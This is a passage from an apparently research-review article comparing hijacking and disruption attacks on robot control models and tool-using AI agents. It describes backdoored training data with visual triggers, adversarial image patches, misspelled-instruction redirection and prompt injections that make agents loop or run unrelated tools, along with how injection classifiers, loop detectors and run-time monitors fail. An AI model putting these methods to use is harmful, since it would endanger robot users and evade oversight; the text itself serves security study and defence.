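In one setting, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that the two gradients conflicted 68% of the time under ordinary training, with an average cosine of −0.103. If the gradients were equally long and ρ were 1%, the bracket would be (0.010 − 0.102)‖*g*ₐ‖² = −0.092‖*g*ₐ‖², so a typical step would make the model worse at the attacker's task. The model still learns something from the tampered examples under ordinary training, presumably because their gradients are longer while it still performs badly on them.

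The new method deals with each problem separately. To make each example more effective, it first adjusts the trigger object's appearance, size and position until the model's attention goes to the object. It then trains separate sets of parameters on normal and tampered examples and merges them at the end. In the Spatial suite with OpenVLA-OFT, target success was 69% using the first step with ordinary training, 20% using only the second step, and 86% using both.

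The table averages the results over all 16 settings. The researchers retrained the older attacks for the comparison, and the tampering rate was 1%.

| Attack | Attacker's task completed | User's task failed |
|---|---|---|
| None (untampered model, trigger in view) | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| BadVLA | not measured | 76.5% |
| GoBA | 13.0% | 80.2% |
| BackdoorVLA | 15.5% | 77.8% |
| The new method | 78.2% | 93.4% |

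The older hijacks still disrupted the arm, but they controlled it much less often. With OpenVLA-OFT in the Goal suite, GoBA made the user's task fail in 94.2% of runs and reached its own target in 35.6%. The untampered model failed in 5.8% of runs with the trigger in view, so the backdoor caused nearly all of the failures. In the same setting, the new method made the task fail only slightly more often, in 96.2% of runs, but reached its target more than twice as often, in 79.4%.

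The new hijack also disrupted more tasks than the retrained BadVLA, the only attack in the table built for disruption. The hijack's target success rate alone was slightly higher than BadVLA's failure rate. Li and colleagues measured failure rates of 98% or more for BadVLA on their three models.

The older hijacking methods may also have been at a disadvantage. For OpenVLA-OFT, Huang, Chen and colleagues trained the older methods from the base model but started their own from a model that had already learned the normal tasks. This could explain some of the difference, though the new method led by just as much on the other three models.

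### Where a hijack turns into disruption

To find out where the hijacks broke down, Huang, Chen and colleagues divided the attacker's task into five stages and recorded how many of 500 triggered runs reached each one. In the Spatial suite, the arm had to:

- approach the cup, to within 8 centimetres
- grasp it with both fingers
- lift it by at least 5 centimetres
- release it
- leave it resting on the plate, almost motionless, for 12 consecutive time steps

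All three hijacks nearly always got the arm to approach the cup, so the trigger worked even in the older attacks, which failed at later steps. With OpenVLA-OFT, GoBA's completion rate fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting and releasing and ended at 7.6%. The arm must therefore have lifted the cup in at least 57% of runs, and in most of those it never let go. BackdoorVLA released the cup in 60% of runs but left it stably on the plate in only 15%. The new method released it in 90% and placed it in 86%. On π0, the final rates were 10% for GoBA, 23% for BackdoorVLA and 82% for the new method.

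By the time these hijacks failed, the arm had often already failed at the user's task. In the same setting, the user's task failed in 94% of GoBA's runs and 87% of BackdoorVLA's. An arm that has picked up the wrong object usually doesn't complete the user's task, whether or not it completes the attacker's.

The stages also show how much target success depends on the choice of target. If the attacker had wanted the arm only to pick up the cup, GoBA's score would have been at least 57% instead of 7.6%, with the same model and runs. Target success may also be a poor measure of harm, since an arm that picks up a knife and holds it in the air fails a strict placement test but may be more dangerous than one that puts the knife down.

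Some attackers may want the arm to fail at a particular stage. *TrapVLA* (2026) describes a backdoor that lets the attacker choose among four such failures: the gripper closes too early, misses the object, opens too early or releases it in the wrong place. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) sorts the effects of training-time attacks into untargeted deviation, targeted hijacking and gradual drift. TrapVLA falls between the first two, but its success rates count only the chosen failure, so they are closer to hijacking rates than to BadVLA's.

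### Trials on a physical arm

Huang, Chen and colleagues also trained a π0.5 model to control a small six-jointed arm. For each of four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl, they used 200 normal demonstrations and two tampered ones. In triggered runs, a blue cup stood on the table, and the attacker's task was to put the cup on a white plate without grasping any of the objects in the user's task.

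The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered runs (57.5%, 95% interval about 47% to 68%) and failed at the user's task in 72 of 80 (90%). The researchers conclude that disrupting the user's task is easier than completing the attacker's. But the arm also failed at the user's task in 32 of 80 runs (40%) with no trigger on the table. Subtracting those failures gives a net disruption rate of 50 points, which is lower than the hijack rate. The net rate has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so there are too few runs to tell which effect is larger.

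Disruption's net figure could also be no higher than 60 points, because an attack can't spoil a run that would have failed anyway. Assuming the backdoor turned no failures into successes, it spoiled 40 of the 48 runs that would have succeeded, or 83%. Disruption is again ahead by that measure.

Without a trigger, the backdoored arm completed the user's tasks in 60% of runs, and the hijack succeeded almost as often. In the hardest task, which had two steps, the arm did what the user asked in 30% of normal runs and what the attacker wanted in 70% of triggered runs. The attacker's task had only one step, so an attacker who chooses an easy task can succeed more often than the user.

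### What the backdoors survived

Huang, Chen and colleagues tested two kinds of defence that an owner could apply without knowing the trigger: further training on normal demonstrations, and compressing or slightly blurring every camera image. They used OpenVLA-OFT in the Spatial suite.

| Defence | Attacker's task completed | Share of target success that survived | User's task completed, no trigger |
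|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Further training, 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 90% | 94.6% |
| Further training, 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 85% | 90.2% |
| JPEG compression | 75.2% | 87% | 92.4% |
| Blur | 72.6% | 84% | 91.0% |

No defence reduced target success by more than about a sixth, and part of the reduction came from making the arm clumsier at everything. The researchers didn't report how often the user's task failed after each defence, so some of the hijacks the defences stopped may have become disruptions, as many of GoBA's did when it was trained on fewer examples.

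Disruption withstood similar treatment even better. *BadVLA* reports average scores of 98% after heavy JPEG compression and 94% after the strongest image noise tested. When the researchers retrained a backdoored model on a different LIBERO suite, scores there ranged from 71% to 100%. The formula gives exactly that lowest score when the retrained model completes 70% of its tasks without the trigger and none with it, so even 71% doesn't mean that the backdoor had weakened.

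Li and colleagues tested a defence against BackdoorVLA that added a protective sentence to each instruction, telling OpenVLA to perform only normal tasks. This stopped every hijack, reducing target success from 75% to zero. But the arm also failed at all of the user's tasks, even with no attacker present, so the defence had the same effect as a plan-disruption attack. Adding noise to the images or the text left target success at about 76%. Having a separate language model screen the instructions reduced it to 55%.

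An owner can also check the demonstrations before training. Zhou and colleagues grouped demonstrations by where the arm ended up. This identified every tampered demonstration when the attacker's task ended in a new place, but failed when it ended in the usual one. The method would not help against BadVLA, which needs no demonstrations of a wrong movement.

Disruption seems easier to detect than hijacking while the arm is running. *TMT* (2026) compares detectors that learn from normal runs of three LIBERO tasks and then monitor a backdoored OpenVLA-OFT on other tasks. The study's own detector, which monitors the model's internal activity, flagged every run disrupted by BadVLA but only 83% of those hijacked by GoBA, with more false alarms in the GoBA test. An older detector, ReDiffuser, flagged 100% of the disrupted runs but only 15% of the hijacked ones. The researchers suggest that a hijacked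 arm is harder to recognise because it reaches, grips and carries much as it would in a normal task. When the detectors had learned from normal runs of every task, the study's own detector caught 95% of the hijacked runs and ReDiffuser caught 69%.

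## Robot policies misled by altered images or instructions

An attacker who can't tamper with a robot's training has to mislead the finished model while it runs. The *AttackVLA* comparison scored these attacks only on whether the arm failed or stayed still. Studies from 2026 go further, with some attacks steering an untampered robot towards a movement or task the attacker chose and others disrupting models the attacker has never inspected.

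### Pushing one movement towards an extreme

A world action model predicts the robot's movements and a short video of what its cameras will see next. Most of these models generate the video while the robot works and base the movements partly on it. Others learn from predicting video during training but don't generate it while the robot works.

In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked eight world action models from four families. For each model, they computed one faint pattern and added it to every camera image in every task. The pattern changes each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker needs white-box access to the model to compute the pattern and control of the camera feed to add it, but doesn't need to compute anything more once the robot is running.

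The pattern targets one of the numbers that make up a movement, such as the arm's motion along one axis. Let α₁ to α_H be the values of that number over the next *H* steps, and *a\** the value the attacker wants. The search chooses the pattern δ to minimise the average of

(1/*H*) Σₕ (αₕ(δ) − *a\**)².

Dai and colleagues set *a\** to the largest value of that number in the dataset and left the other numbers free. They measured success by comparing the movement with and without the pattern on the same image:

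Shift = 100% × (average attacked value − average normal value) / (half the number's range).

A shift of 100% would move the number from the middle of its range to the extreme, and a shift near zero means no net movement towards the target.

For comparison, they used random noise and an untargeted attack from *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026). This attack searches for a faint image change that moves the robot's actions as far as possible from normal, in any direction. It needs only black-box access, but repeats the search each time the robot plans its next movements. All three methods were limited to 4 colour steps. The table gives the range over the four LIBERO suites for two of the models.

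| Condition | FastWAM: tasks completed | FastWAM: shift | FastWAM-Joint: tasks completed | FastWAM-Joint: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94% to 99% | about 0% | 98% to 100% | about 0% |
| Random noise | 52% to 95% | −1% to 1% | 75% to 98% | 0% to 1% |
| BadWAM | 57% to 97% | −1% to 1% | 70% to 99% | −1% to 2% |
| SteerTrace | 0% | 58% to 91% | 0% | 56% to 76% |

Other results varied more. LingBot-VA, which predicts video and actions in sequence, shifted by only 18% to 20% but completed no more than 11% of its tasks in any suite. On RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks, seven models shifted by 29% to 85% and completed at most 2% of tasks.

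### Failure without steering

Dai and colleagues conclude that task failure and targeted control are distinct. Their results show that a robot can fail without being steered. In the suite of long tasks, random noise cut FastWAM's success from 94% to 52% while shifting the chosen movement by less than 1%. The results don't show that a robot can be steered and still complete its task. Every large shift came with a success rate near zero, which is unsurprising because an arm that keeps pulling to one side can't do much else.

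The near-zero shift for BadWAM is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shift is a signed average and pushes in opposite directions cancel out. An untargeted attack could move the arm far at every step and still produce a shift of zero.

BadWAM was also barely effective under these conditions. Averaged over the four suites, FastWAM completed 82% of its tasks under BadWAM and 79% under random noise, while FastWAM-Joint completed 86% under BadWAM and 88% under noise. Li, Yang and Wang normally allow changes about twice as large, and at that size the attack cut FastWAM's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%. When they varied the limit on the size of the changes for another version of BadWAM, one model's success rate fell from 97% at a sixth of the usual limit to 63% at the usual limit and zero at just over three times that.

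The comparison therefore mixes two differences, because SteerTrace had both a target and access to gradients. An untargeted attack with gradients would separate their effects. Li, Yang and Wang ran one at their larger limit, and two models still completed 49% and 53% of their tasks. SteerTrace stopped FastWAM-Joint completely with half that limit. Aiming for an extreme may cause failure more effectively than pushing away from the normal action, perhaps because steady pushes in one direction add up while changing pushes partly cancel. But the untargeted search ran for only 16 steps at the start of each run, so less searching may explain some of the gap.

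SteerTrace also does not hijack a task. The attacker controls only the direction of movement, which might be enough to sweep a glass off a table but not to pick up a particular object and hand it to someone. A 91% shift is therefore not comparable to a 91% target success rate.

### Where the steering effect sits

To find which parts of a model transmit the attack's effect, Dai and colleagues replaced internal values in an attacked run with those from a normal run and measured how much of the effect disappeared. In the five models whose movements draw on the predicted video, restoring the internal representation of the future frames removed 61% to 94% of the effect. When the attack pattern also had to leave the predicted video almost unchanged, the effect in three of the five models depended mainly on the representation of the current image instead, and restoring that representation removed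 87% to 99% of it. Such attacks can therefore evade a run-time monitor that checks only the predicted video.

The push depended on a small part of each network. Restoring 1,024 neurons, or 0.36% of those in the layers examined, removed 72% to 96% of it in six models, while restoring the same number of randomly chosen neurons removed at most 4%. The researchers also split the internal change into separate directions and ranked them by size. The largest accounted for 41% to 66% of the change (measured as squared magnitude) but reproduced at most 7% of the push by itself. The next 15 accounted for only 11% to 18%, yet removing them cancelled 96% to 99% of the push in seven of the eight models.

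Most of the changes the pattern causes inside a model therefore have little to do with steering, but they may still make the robot fail. If they do, restoring the 1,024 neurons would stop the push but leave the robot unable to finish its task. That would be much stronger evidence that failure and control are distinct. The measurements track the push rather than task success, so they can't settle whether this happens.

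### Steering towards a whole task

An altered image can also make a robot complete a task the attacker chose. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked three models that produce an intermediate plan before moving, such as a box around the object to grasp or a short text naming the next step. With white-box access, they optimised a patch so that both the plan and the movements served the attacker's task. The arm completed that task in 53% of simulated runs on average, against 5% for a patch optimised on the movements alone and 2% for random noise. An explicit plan seems to be a convenient target for a hijacker, much like the written steps of a household planner.

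The size of the patch determined whether the attack hijacked the robot or disrupted it. With a patch covering about 1.9% of the image, one of the models, MolmoAct, mostly did what the user asked. At 2.6% the arm nearly stopped moving, so a hijack that is too weak can end up as a disruption. With larger patches, the arm increasingly did the attacker's task.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues also printed a patch and laid it on a table in front of a real robot arm. The user told the arm to pick up a carrot, while the attacker wanted it to pick up a knife. The patch corrupted the plan at least once in 13 of 15 trials, but the arm picked up the knife in only 5 (33%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 58%). They then tested two patches as tablecloths, with objects on top, in 50 trials each. The arm picked up the knife in 38% of trials with one patch and 34% with the other.

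### Small edits to the instruction

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes a few characters of the user's instruction without altering the images. The edited instruction had to remain readable as the original command and could not name the attacker's target. For example, a misspelling of "stove" led a robot arm to put a bowl on a plate instead.

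A vision-language-action model rereads the instruction each time it chooses its next movements, so one edit affects the whole run, including the later camera images. An edit that looks promising on the first image may fail a few seconds later, so the researchers tested candidate edits in complete runs. They compared the arm's movements with those the same model made when told to do the attacker's task. They then added the situations each candidate led to to the search and repeated it.

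The results include only cases in which the model completed the user's task when given the original instruction and the attacker's task when explicitly told to do it. An attack succeeded if the arm reached the attacker's target and failed the user's task. The table averages the results over the four LIBERO suites.

| Model | Attack succeeded | User's task failed | Attacker's target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
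| OpenVLA | 91.8% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| MolmoAct | 93.4% | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.5% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| Octo | 88.6% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| SmolVLA | 94.7% | 96.1% | 95.3% |
| GR00T-N1 | 96.8% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.9% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| π0-FAST | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| VLA-0 | 82.8% | 84.4% | 83.7% |

Successful edits changed between 2.4 and 5.4 characters, depending on the model.

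These hijacking rates are much higher than those image attacks have achieved, but they count only the 69% of cases in which OpenVLA could do the attacker's task when told to. Over all cases, the attack could have succeeded in at most about 64%. The attacker also tests the edits on the victim's own model, in the same scene and from the same starting position. The rates therefore measure how often a search finds a working edit for a known scene, which is easier than writing an edit that works on the first try in an unfamiliar one.

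The user's task failed only 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points more often than the arm reached the attacker's target. This gap may understate how much easier disruption is than hijacking, because the search was designed to find edits that reached the target. If it returned no edit, the researchers counted the case as neither a failure nor a hit. A search for edits that merely cause failure might have succeeded in some of those cases.

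Puthumanaillam and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's internal representation of the misspelt destination. When they replaced π0.5's internal values for that word with those for the correct spelling, the arm's first movements no longer resembled the attacker's task. Replacing the values for words such as "put" or "bowl" made little difference. The test covered only the start of a run on one model.

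The benchmark may make such redirections easier. The models had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, where each suite has only ten tasks. If a corrupted destination leaves the model without a clear goal, it may fall back on another task it has learned, which could be the attacker's. A robot with thousands of tasks would have many more wrong ones to fall back on. The researchers also tried the attack on a physical arm with three models, and success at the user's task fell sharply. They searched for the edits on the arm itself, so these trials don't test whether an edit found elsewhere would work.

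### A patch that resembles the robot's arm

Despite its name, *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an untargeted attack. The goal was a patch that makes a robot fail even when the robot runs a different model from the one used to design the patch. Older patches distort the movements of a particular model, and models encode movements differently. But every model that works from camera images has to locate the robot's arm before it can plan a path to an object.

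The patch covers 5% of the image. It is designed to weaken the internal features that represent the real arm and to produce arm-like features of its own. The model then plans from the wrong starting point. Even a plain photograph of an arm in place of the patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate in one suite from 16% to 66%. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) supports this explanation by reporting that UADA, an older attack that only tries to make movements wrong, also produces patches with strong robot-like features.

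Fu and colleagues designed their patch on an OpenVLA model fine-tuned for the Spatial suite, where it made every task fail. They then tried it on 11 other models. The table shows those models' average failure rates by family. The UADA and TMA results in it are for the versions that attack the three numbers for the arm's change in position.

| Condition | Other OpenVLA models (3) | UniVLA (4) | CronusVLA (4) |
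|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29% | 5% | 8% |
| Random noise | 34% | 7% | 10% |
| TMA | 73% | 23% | 11% |
| UADA | 96% | 18% | 13% |
| VLA-Hijack | 100% | 74% | 21% |

Across all 11 models, the failure rate averaged 62% with the patch and 13% without an attack, but the effect varied widely between model families. The patch worked on nearly every OpenVLA task and most UniVLA tasks, but raised CronusVLA's failure rate by only 13 percentage points. CronusVLA uses several successive frames, which might help it keep track of the real arm, although the experiments don't isolate the cause.

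The patch also worked in simulation when Fu and colleagues designed it from images of real robots, with an average failure rate of 64% across 12 models. With the older patches, the average was 18% to 21%, lower than with the photograph of an arm (23%).

### Whether disruption carries over better than hijacking

Disruption probably transfers between models better than hijacking does. An attack that impairs an ability many models share, such as locating the robot's arm, can make the task fail whatever a model does next. A hijacker also needs the new model to turn the altered input into the right sequence of movements.

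Disruption can transfer almost completely between models that share components. In *TAPDreamer*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed a patch using only a public image encoder, the component that turns pictures into internal features, which several world action models reuse. Without access to the rest of the models, they reduced success to 1% on two versions of DreamWAM and 11% on Motus, compared with 82% to 86% for random patches. On a physical arm, a patch already used against FastWAM cut DreamWAM's success from 80% to 20%. But older patches designed on vision-language-action models disrupted FastWAM little more than a random patch did. It completed 76% to 77% of tasks with the older patches and 81% with the random one.

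*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) also found substantial transfer between world action models, with patches designed on FastWAM reducing another model's success from 99% to between 37% and 42%. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) found that a patch's effect on OpenVLA depended on how closely OpenVLA was related to the model the patch was designed on. With a random patch, OpenVLA completed 49% of its tasks. Patches designed on the model from which OpenVLA was built lowered this to between 33% and 41%, and those from a partly related model lowered it to about 44%. Patches from an unrelated model had little effect beyond that of a random patch.

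BadWAM's transfer results are weaker than they look. Li, Yang and Wang report that transferred attacks were only 2.0 to 4.7 points weaker than attacks computed on the target model, but the three models share the same underlying video model, and noise alone causes most of the failures. On the two models with noise results, the disruption-only version of BadWAM beat noise by 9 to 10 points when computed on the target model and by 4 to 7 points when transferred, so it lost about a quarter to a half of its advantage over noise.

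TRAP offers the clearest measurement of how well hijacking transfers between models. Huang, Zhu and colleagues tested their patches on a differently trained version of MolmoAct and on a version of InstructVLA that also receives the robot's joint state. The share of runs in which the arm completed the attacker's task fell from 48% to 18% on MolmoAct and from 33% to 9% on InstructVLA. On the new InstructVLA version, the arm's path was on average closer to the user's task than to the attacker's. Both versions were closely related to the original models. In the same kind of transfer, VLA-Hijack still disrupted almost every OpenVLA task.

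This suggests that disruption transfers better, but the studies used different models, patches and tasks. Dai and colleagues computed a new pattern for each model, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for edits on the model under attack, so neither set of hijacking rates measures transfer. The results for UADA and TMA come from the same models, but Fu and colleagues scored both by task failure, even though TMA aims for a chosen movement. UADA caused more failures on unseen models when the attacks targeted three movement numbers (38% versus 32%), but TMA caused more when they targeted one (28% versus 18%).

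TRAP's transfer figures have the opposite limitation, because they measure only how often the arm completed the attacker's task. Some patches that failed to make it do so may still have stopped it from doing what the user asked. Testing the same targeted patches on unseen models and recording both outcomes would show how often a failed hijack still disrupts the user's task.

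## Tool-using assistants made to loop or take an irrelevant step

A software assistant receives its requests, emails and tool results as text, so an attacker may need only a sentence to disrupt it. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) made the main early argument that researchers had neglected this threat. Previous studies had looked for openly harmful actions, such as sending a user's money to a stranger. Zhang and colleagues expected such attacks to face other safeguards, because a bank may require further authorisation and a filter can recognise an order to transfer money. An attack that only makes an agent repeat itself or take a pointless step needs no harmful instruction and can target almost any agent. They concluded that disruption is harder to detect. Their experiments support this for filters that look for harmful wording, but a loop is often easy to see in the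 record of the agent's actions.

### Results on emulated assistants

Most of the tests used an emulator, in which a second language model simulates the tools. When the agent calls a messaging or banking service, that model writes a plausible reply, so the researchers didn't need an account with each service. The emulator included 144 test cases covering 36 toolkits and more than 300 tools. The agents ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo by default, with some tests on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Newer models have since replaced all three.

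The attacker had black-box access, knew a few of the agent's possible actions, and added a sentence to the end of the user's request. In the looping attack, the sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and repeat the last action many times. In the irrelevant-function attack, it was an instruction to run a harmless tool unrelated to the task. GPT-4 chose that tool and wrote the instruction for each test case.

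The agents failed at 15.3% of tasks with no attack, 59.4% under the looping attack and 26.4% under the irrelevant-function attack. Looping therefore raised the failure rate by 44.1 percentage points, and the irrelevant function raised it by 11.1. Assuming that neither attack made a run succeed that would otherwise have failed, looping caused failure in 52% of the runs that would have succeeded, and the irrelevant function did so in 13%. The effect of looping varied widely between models. It raised the failure rate from 9.1% to 32.1% on GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% on Claude 2.

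In 2024, Zhang and colleagues called the full 59.4% failure rate the attack success rate. In the version published in 2025, they define attack success as the increase over the base failure rate, which makes the same result 44.1%.

The figures for both attacks give the share of runs in which the agent itself judged, at the end, that it hadn't solved the task. They don't measure how often the agent obeyed the attacker. A run in which the agent used the irrelevant tool and then finished the user's task wouldn't be counted, while a run in which it ignored the order but failed for some other reason would be. The true rate at which the agent ran the attacker's function could therefore be higher or lower than 26.4%.

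The agent judged its own success, which adds another uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues manually checked every run without an attack and about a tenth of the attacked runs, and found false-positive rates of 1.3% and 2.1%. These are presumably successes that the agent recorded as failures. The opposite mistake seems more likely under attack, because an agent told to replace the user's task may complete the new one and record a success. The study gives no rate for that mistake, so it may understate how much disruption the irrelevant function caused.

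The researchers also tried to confuse the agents without giving them an instruction, by paraphrasing the request, replacing letters with look-alike characters, or adding a nonsense string optimised on another model. On GPT-3.5-Turbo the failure rate stayed between 14.2% and 15.5%, about the base rate. The only clear effect was on Claude 2, where the nonsense string raised the failure rate from 10.5% to 20.0%. The disruption that worked depended on the agent obeying a particular instruction, as a hijack does. A string optimised on the agent's own model might have done better, as the white-box suffixes did against household planners.

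### When the attack arrives in an email

Only the user, or someone who controls the channel between the user and the agent, can add text to the user's request. Outsiders usually have to rely on indirect injection. To test indirect injection, Zhang and colleagues built two working agents, one that reads and sends email through Gmail and one that analyses spreadsheet files. Both completed every task when there was no attack. The table shows how often they failed under attack.

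| Agent and attack | Attack in the user's request | Attack in an email or file |
|---|---|---|
| Email agent, looping | 90% | 20% |
| Email agent, irrelevant function | 75% | 60% |
| Spreadsheet agent, looping | 85% | 0% |
| Spreadsheet agent, irrelevant function | 90% | 0% |

The irrelevant-function attack worked much better here than in the emulator, probably because the researchers wrote these orders by hand instead of having GPT-4 generate them. This suggests that weaker attack text caused part of the large gap between the two attacks in the emulator.

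Looping was otherwise the more effective attack on the email agent, but the irrelevant function caused more failures when the text arrived in an email. The pattern was similar when one email agent passed the attack to another, with failure rates of 30% for looping and 50% for the irrelevant function. The researchers suggest that an agent may ignore a message telling it to repeat its previous actions, but that an email agent is more likely to act on an order to send an email to some address because the order is relevant to its work. The reversal for emailed text rests on few cases, since the study used 20 email templates. If each failure rate for the emailed attacks comes from 20 runs, the 95% intervals are about 8% to 42% for looping and 39% to 78% for the irrelevant function.

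The spreadsheet agent kept to its task even when the file contained only the attacker's instruction, perhaps because an agent built to analyse numbers gives less weight to text. But when the attacker controlled the spreadsheet agent directly and an email agent used its results, the email agent failed in 80% of looping attacks and 75% of irrelevant-function attacks.

The disruption didn't last. The agent carried out all 10 new instructions the researchers gave it, even with a successful looping attack still in the conversation history. A user who asked again would probably have got the task done, unless the agent reread the hostile email.

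### What the model flagged as harmful

To test whether disruption is harder to detect, Zhang and colleagues gave each instruction to the agent's own model before the agent acted on it. They first asked it whether the instruction could be harmful or violate the user agreement. That question favours detecting openly harmful attacks, so they then asked whether the instruction would deliberately cause the model to malfunction. For comparison, they used prompts from an earlier study of prompt injection, some meant to cause direct harm and others to steal data. They gave the model either the attacker's text alone or the full instruction, including the user's request.

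| Attack | Harm question: attack text alone | Harm question: full instruction | Malfunction question: attack text alone | Malfunction question: full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 90.0% | 83.7% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| Data theft | 100% | 100% | 78.1% | 69.3% |
| Looping | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| Irrelevant function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model missed every looping and irrelevant-function attack when asked about harm. Asking about malfunction instead helped it catch only looping attacks, and only when it saw the full instruction. Even then, it flagged harmful hijacks more often than looping attacks.

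But the experiment compares harmful requests with harmless ones, not hijacking with disruption. The irrelevant-function attack specifies an action for the agent to take, so it differs from a hijack only in how it is scored. The model never flagged this attack under either question, so a hijack with a harmless-looking target was at least as hard to detect as a loop, and harder on the malfunction question.

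The answers to the harm question were also correct in a narrow sense, since an order to repeat an action or open an unrelated tool isn't harmful in itself. Such an order is recognizable as an attack because the user didn't ask for it, but neither question mentioned the user's wishes.

### Filters that read incoming text

Before an agent reads a tool result, companies now often screen it with a small classifier trained to recognise prompt injection. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of these classifiers, along with two general language models that were given the user's request and asked whether a tool result was meant to make the assistant do something else. Liu set the threshold for each detector so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text.

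Detection depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. On BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, tables and code, the hardest to detect were those asking for an unrelated but harmless task, much like the irrelevant function in *Breaking Agents*. One classifier, PIGuard, caught 93% of these, but its training data included data from the same benchmark. The next best detector in the comparison caught 39%, and the rest caught 20% or less.

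Another group of injections disrupts the agent by spoiling its answer to the user's own question, for example by having it write the answer backwards. The classifier Sheltron caught 87% of these injections, while a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, caught 1%. Qwen did better on attacks that get the agent to write actively malicious code, catching 61% to Sheltron's 16%. Liu notes that the language models were asked about actions, so the wording of the question may partly explain their weakness on spoiled answers. These figures are not evidence that disruption as a class is harder to recognise from its text than hijacking.

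Filters can also disrupt an agent when there is no attacker. At its default threshold, the PIGuard filter flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results in AgentDojo, including a message confirming a password change. An assistant that discarded flagged results, or stopped to ask a person about them, would be interrupted in 60% of the tasks.

An attacker can avoid much of this screening by leaving out explicit instructions. Liu, Wang and Xu (2025) found in *WAInjectBench* that detectors for web agents largely fail on such attacks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test on 8,400 emails, some of which falsely claimed that the user had authorised an action. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 distinguished these from neutral emails with an AUROC of 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

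An agent that can recognise an attack may still fail to resist it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that some models identify injections when asked to look for them, but follow the same injections while carrying out a task.

### Loops in the record of a run

A log of the agent's tool calls offers a different kind of evidence, because it records what the agent did whatever the attacker wrote. Loops are the simplest case. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, detect them with an exact-match rule. If *a*ₜ is the tool call at step *t* and *o*ₜ the result it returned, step *t* is a repeat when

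(*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) = (*a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ) for some earlier step *i*.

The rule ignores differences in formatting. It also doesn't count a repeated call that returns something new, such as a second delivery check that shows the parcel has moved. The coding agent OpenHands uses a stricter test, and flags itself as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Either rule would catch many runs in which an attacker makes an agent repeat its last action, and neither needs a model to interpret the attacker's words. But exact matching could miss an agent made to send the same email over and over, because each result might contain a new message number.

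A detected loop doesn't mean there was an attack. Chen and colleagues found loops in ordinary runs of every model family they tested. With its full history available, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks on a benchmark of long tool-use problems, and this rose to 57.3% when the agent had to summarise its history to save space. With compressed histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of runs that contained a loop and 12% of those that didn't.

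These loops were often a symptom of a failing run rather than its cause. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to avoid them, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but task success barely changed (25.1% to 25.9%). The same training raised success on the larger Qwen3-32B from 37.7% to 44.8%. An operator who sees a loop therefore has good reason to inspect the run, but can't tell from the loop alone whether someone caused it or whether stopping it would save the task.

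Loops are harder to detect automatically because some repetition is useful. An assistant comparing ten companies may call the same price tool ten times. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant, of which 57 contained a useless cycle. A detector that looked only for repeated sequences of steps found 88% of those 57 runs, but just 30% of its alerts were correct. Adding a check for similar outputs raised that share to 62%, and the detector still found 86% of the runs, or 49, with about 30 false alarms.

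Somebody also has to act on the alert or set a limit in advance. In *Breaking Agents*, the looping attack was meant to keep the agent busy until it reached its maximum number of steps. Popular frameworks provide such limits, but developers sometimes leave them out or put them in the wrong place. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. One program kept calling its model as long as the model's output included a request for another web search, adding to the context each time. In a program like that, a looping attack could run up a bill until something outside the agent stopped it. But a step limit does little against an attacker who makes each step slower.

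### Failures and hijacks that repeat nothing

Disruption is much harder to see when the agent gives up. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 660 runs of customer-service agents, 596 of which failed. In most of the failures, the agent stopped early without any error appearing, often by politely handing the customer to a human. No attack caused these failures, but an attacker who persuaded an agent to give up might leave a similar record.

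| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Language model asked whether the run failed | 0.433 |
| Loop detector | 0.670 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Distance of the model's internal activity from that in successful runs | 0.787 |

The loop detector did worse than counting steps, since an agent can give up without repeating anything. The language model did no better than chance, partly because a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one. The best method needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a closed model doesn't have. It would also produce many false alarms where failures are rare. With the threshold set to flag 10% of good runs, only a quarter of alerts would be for real failures if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

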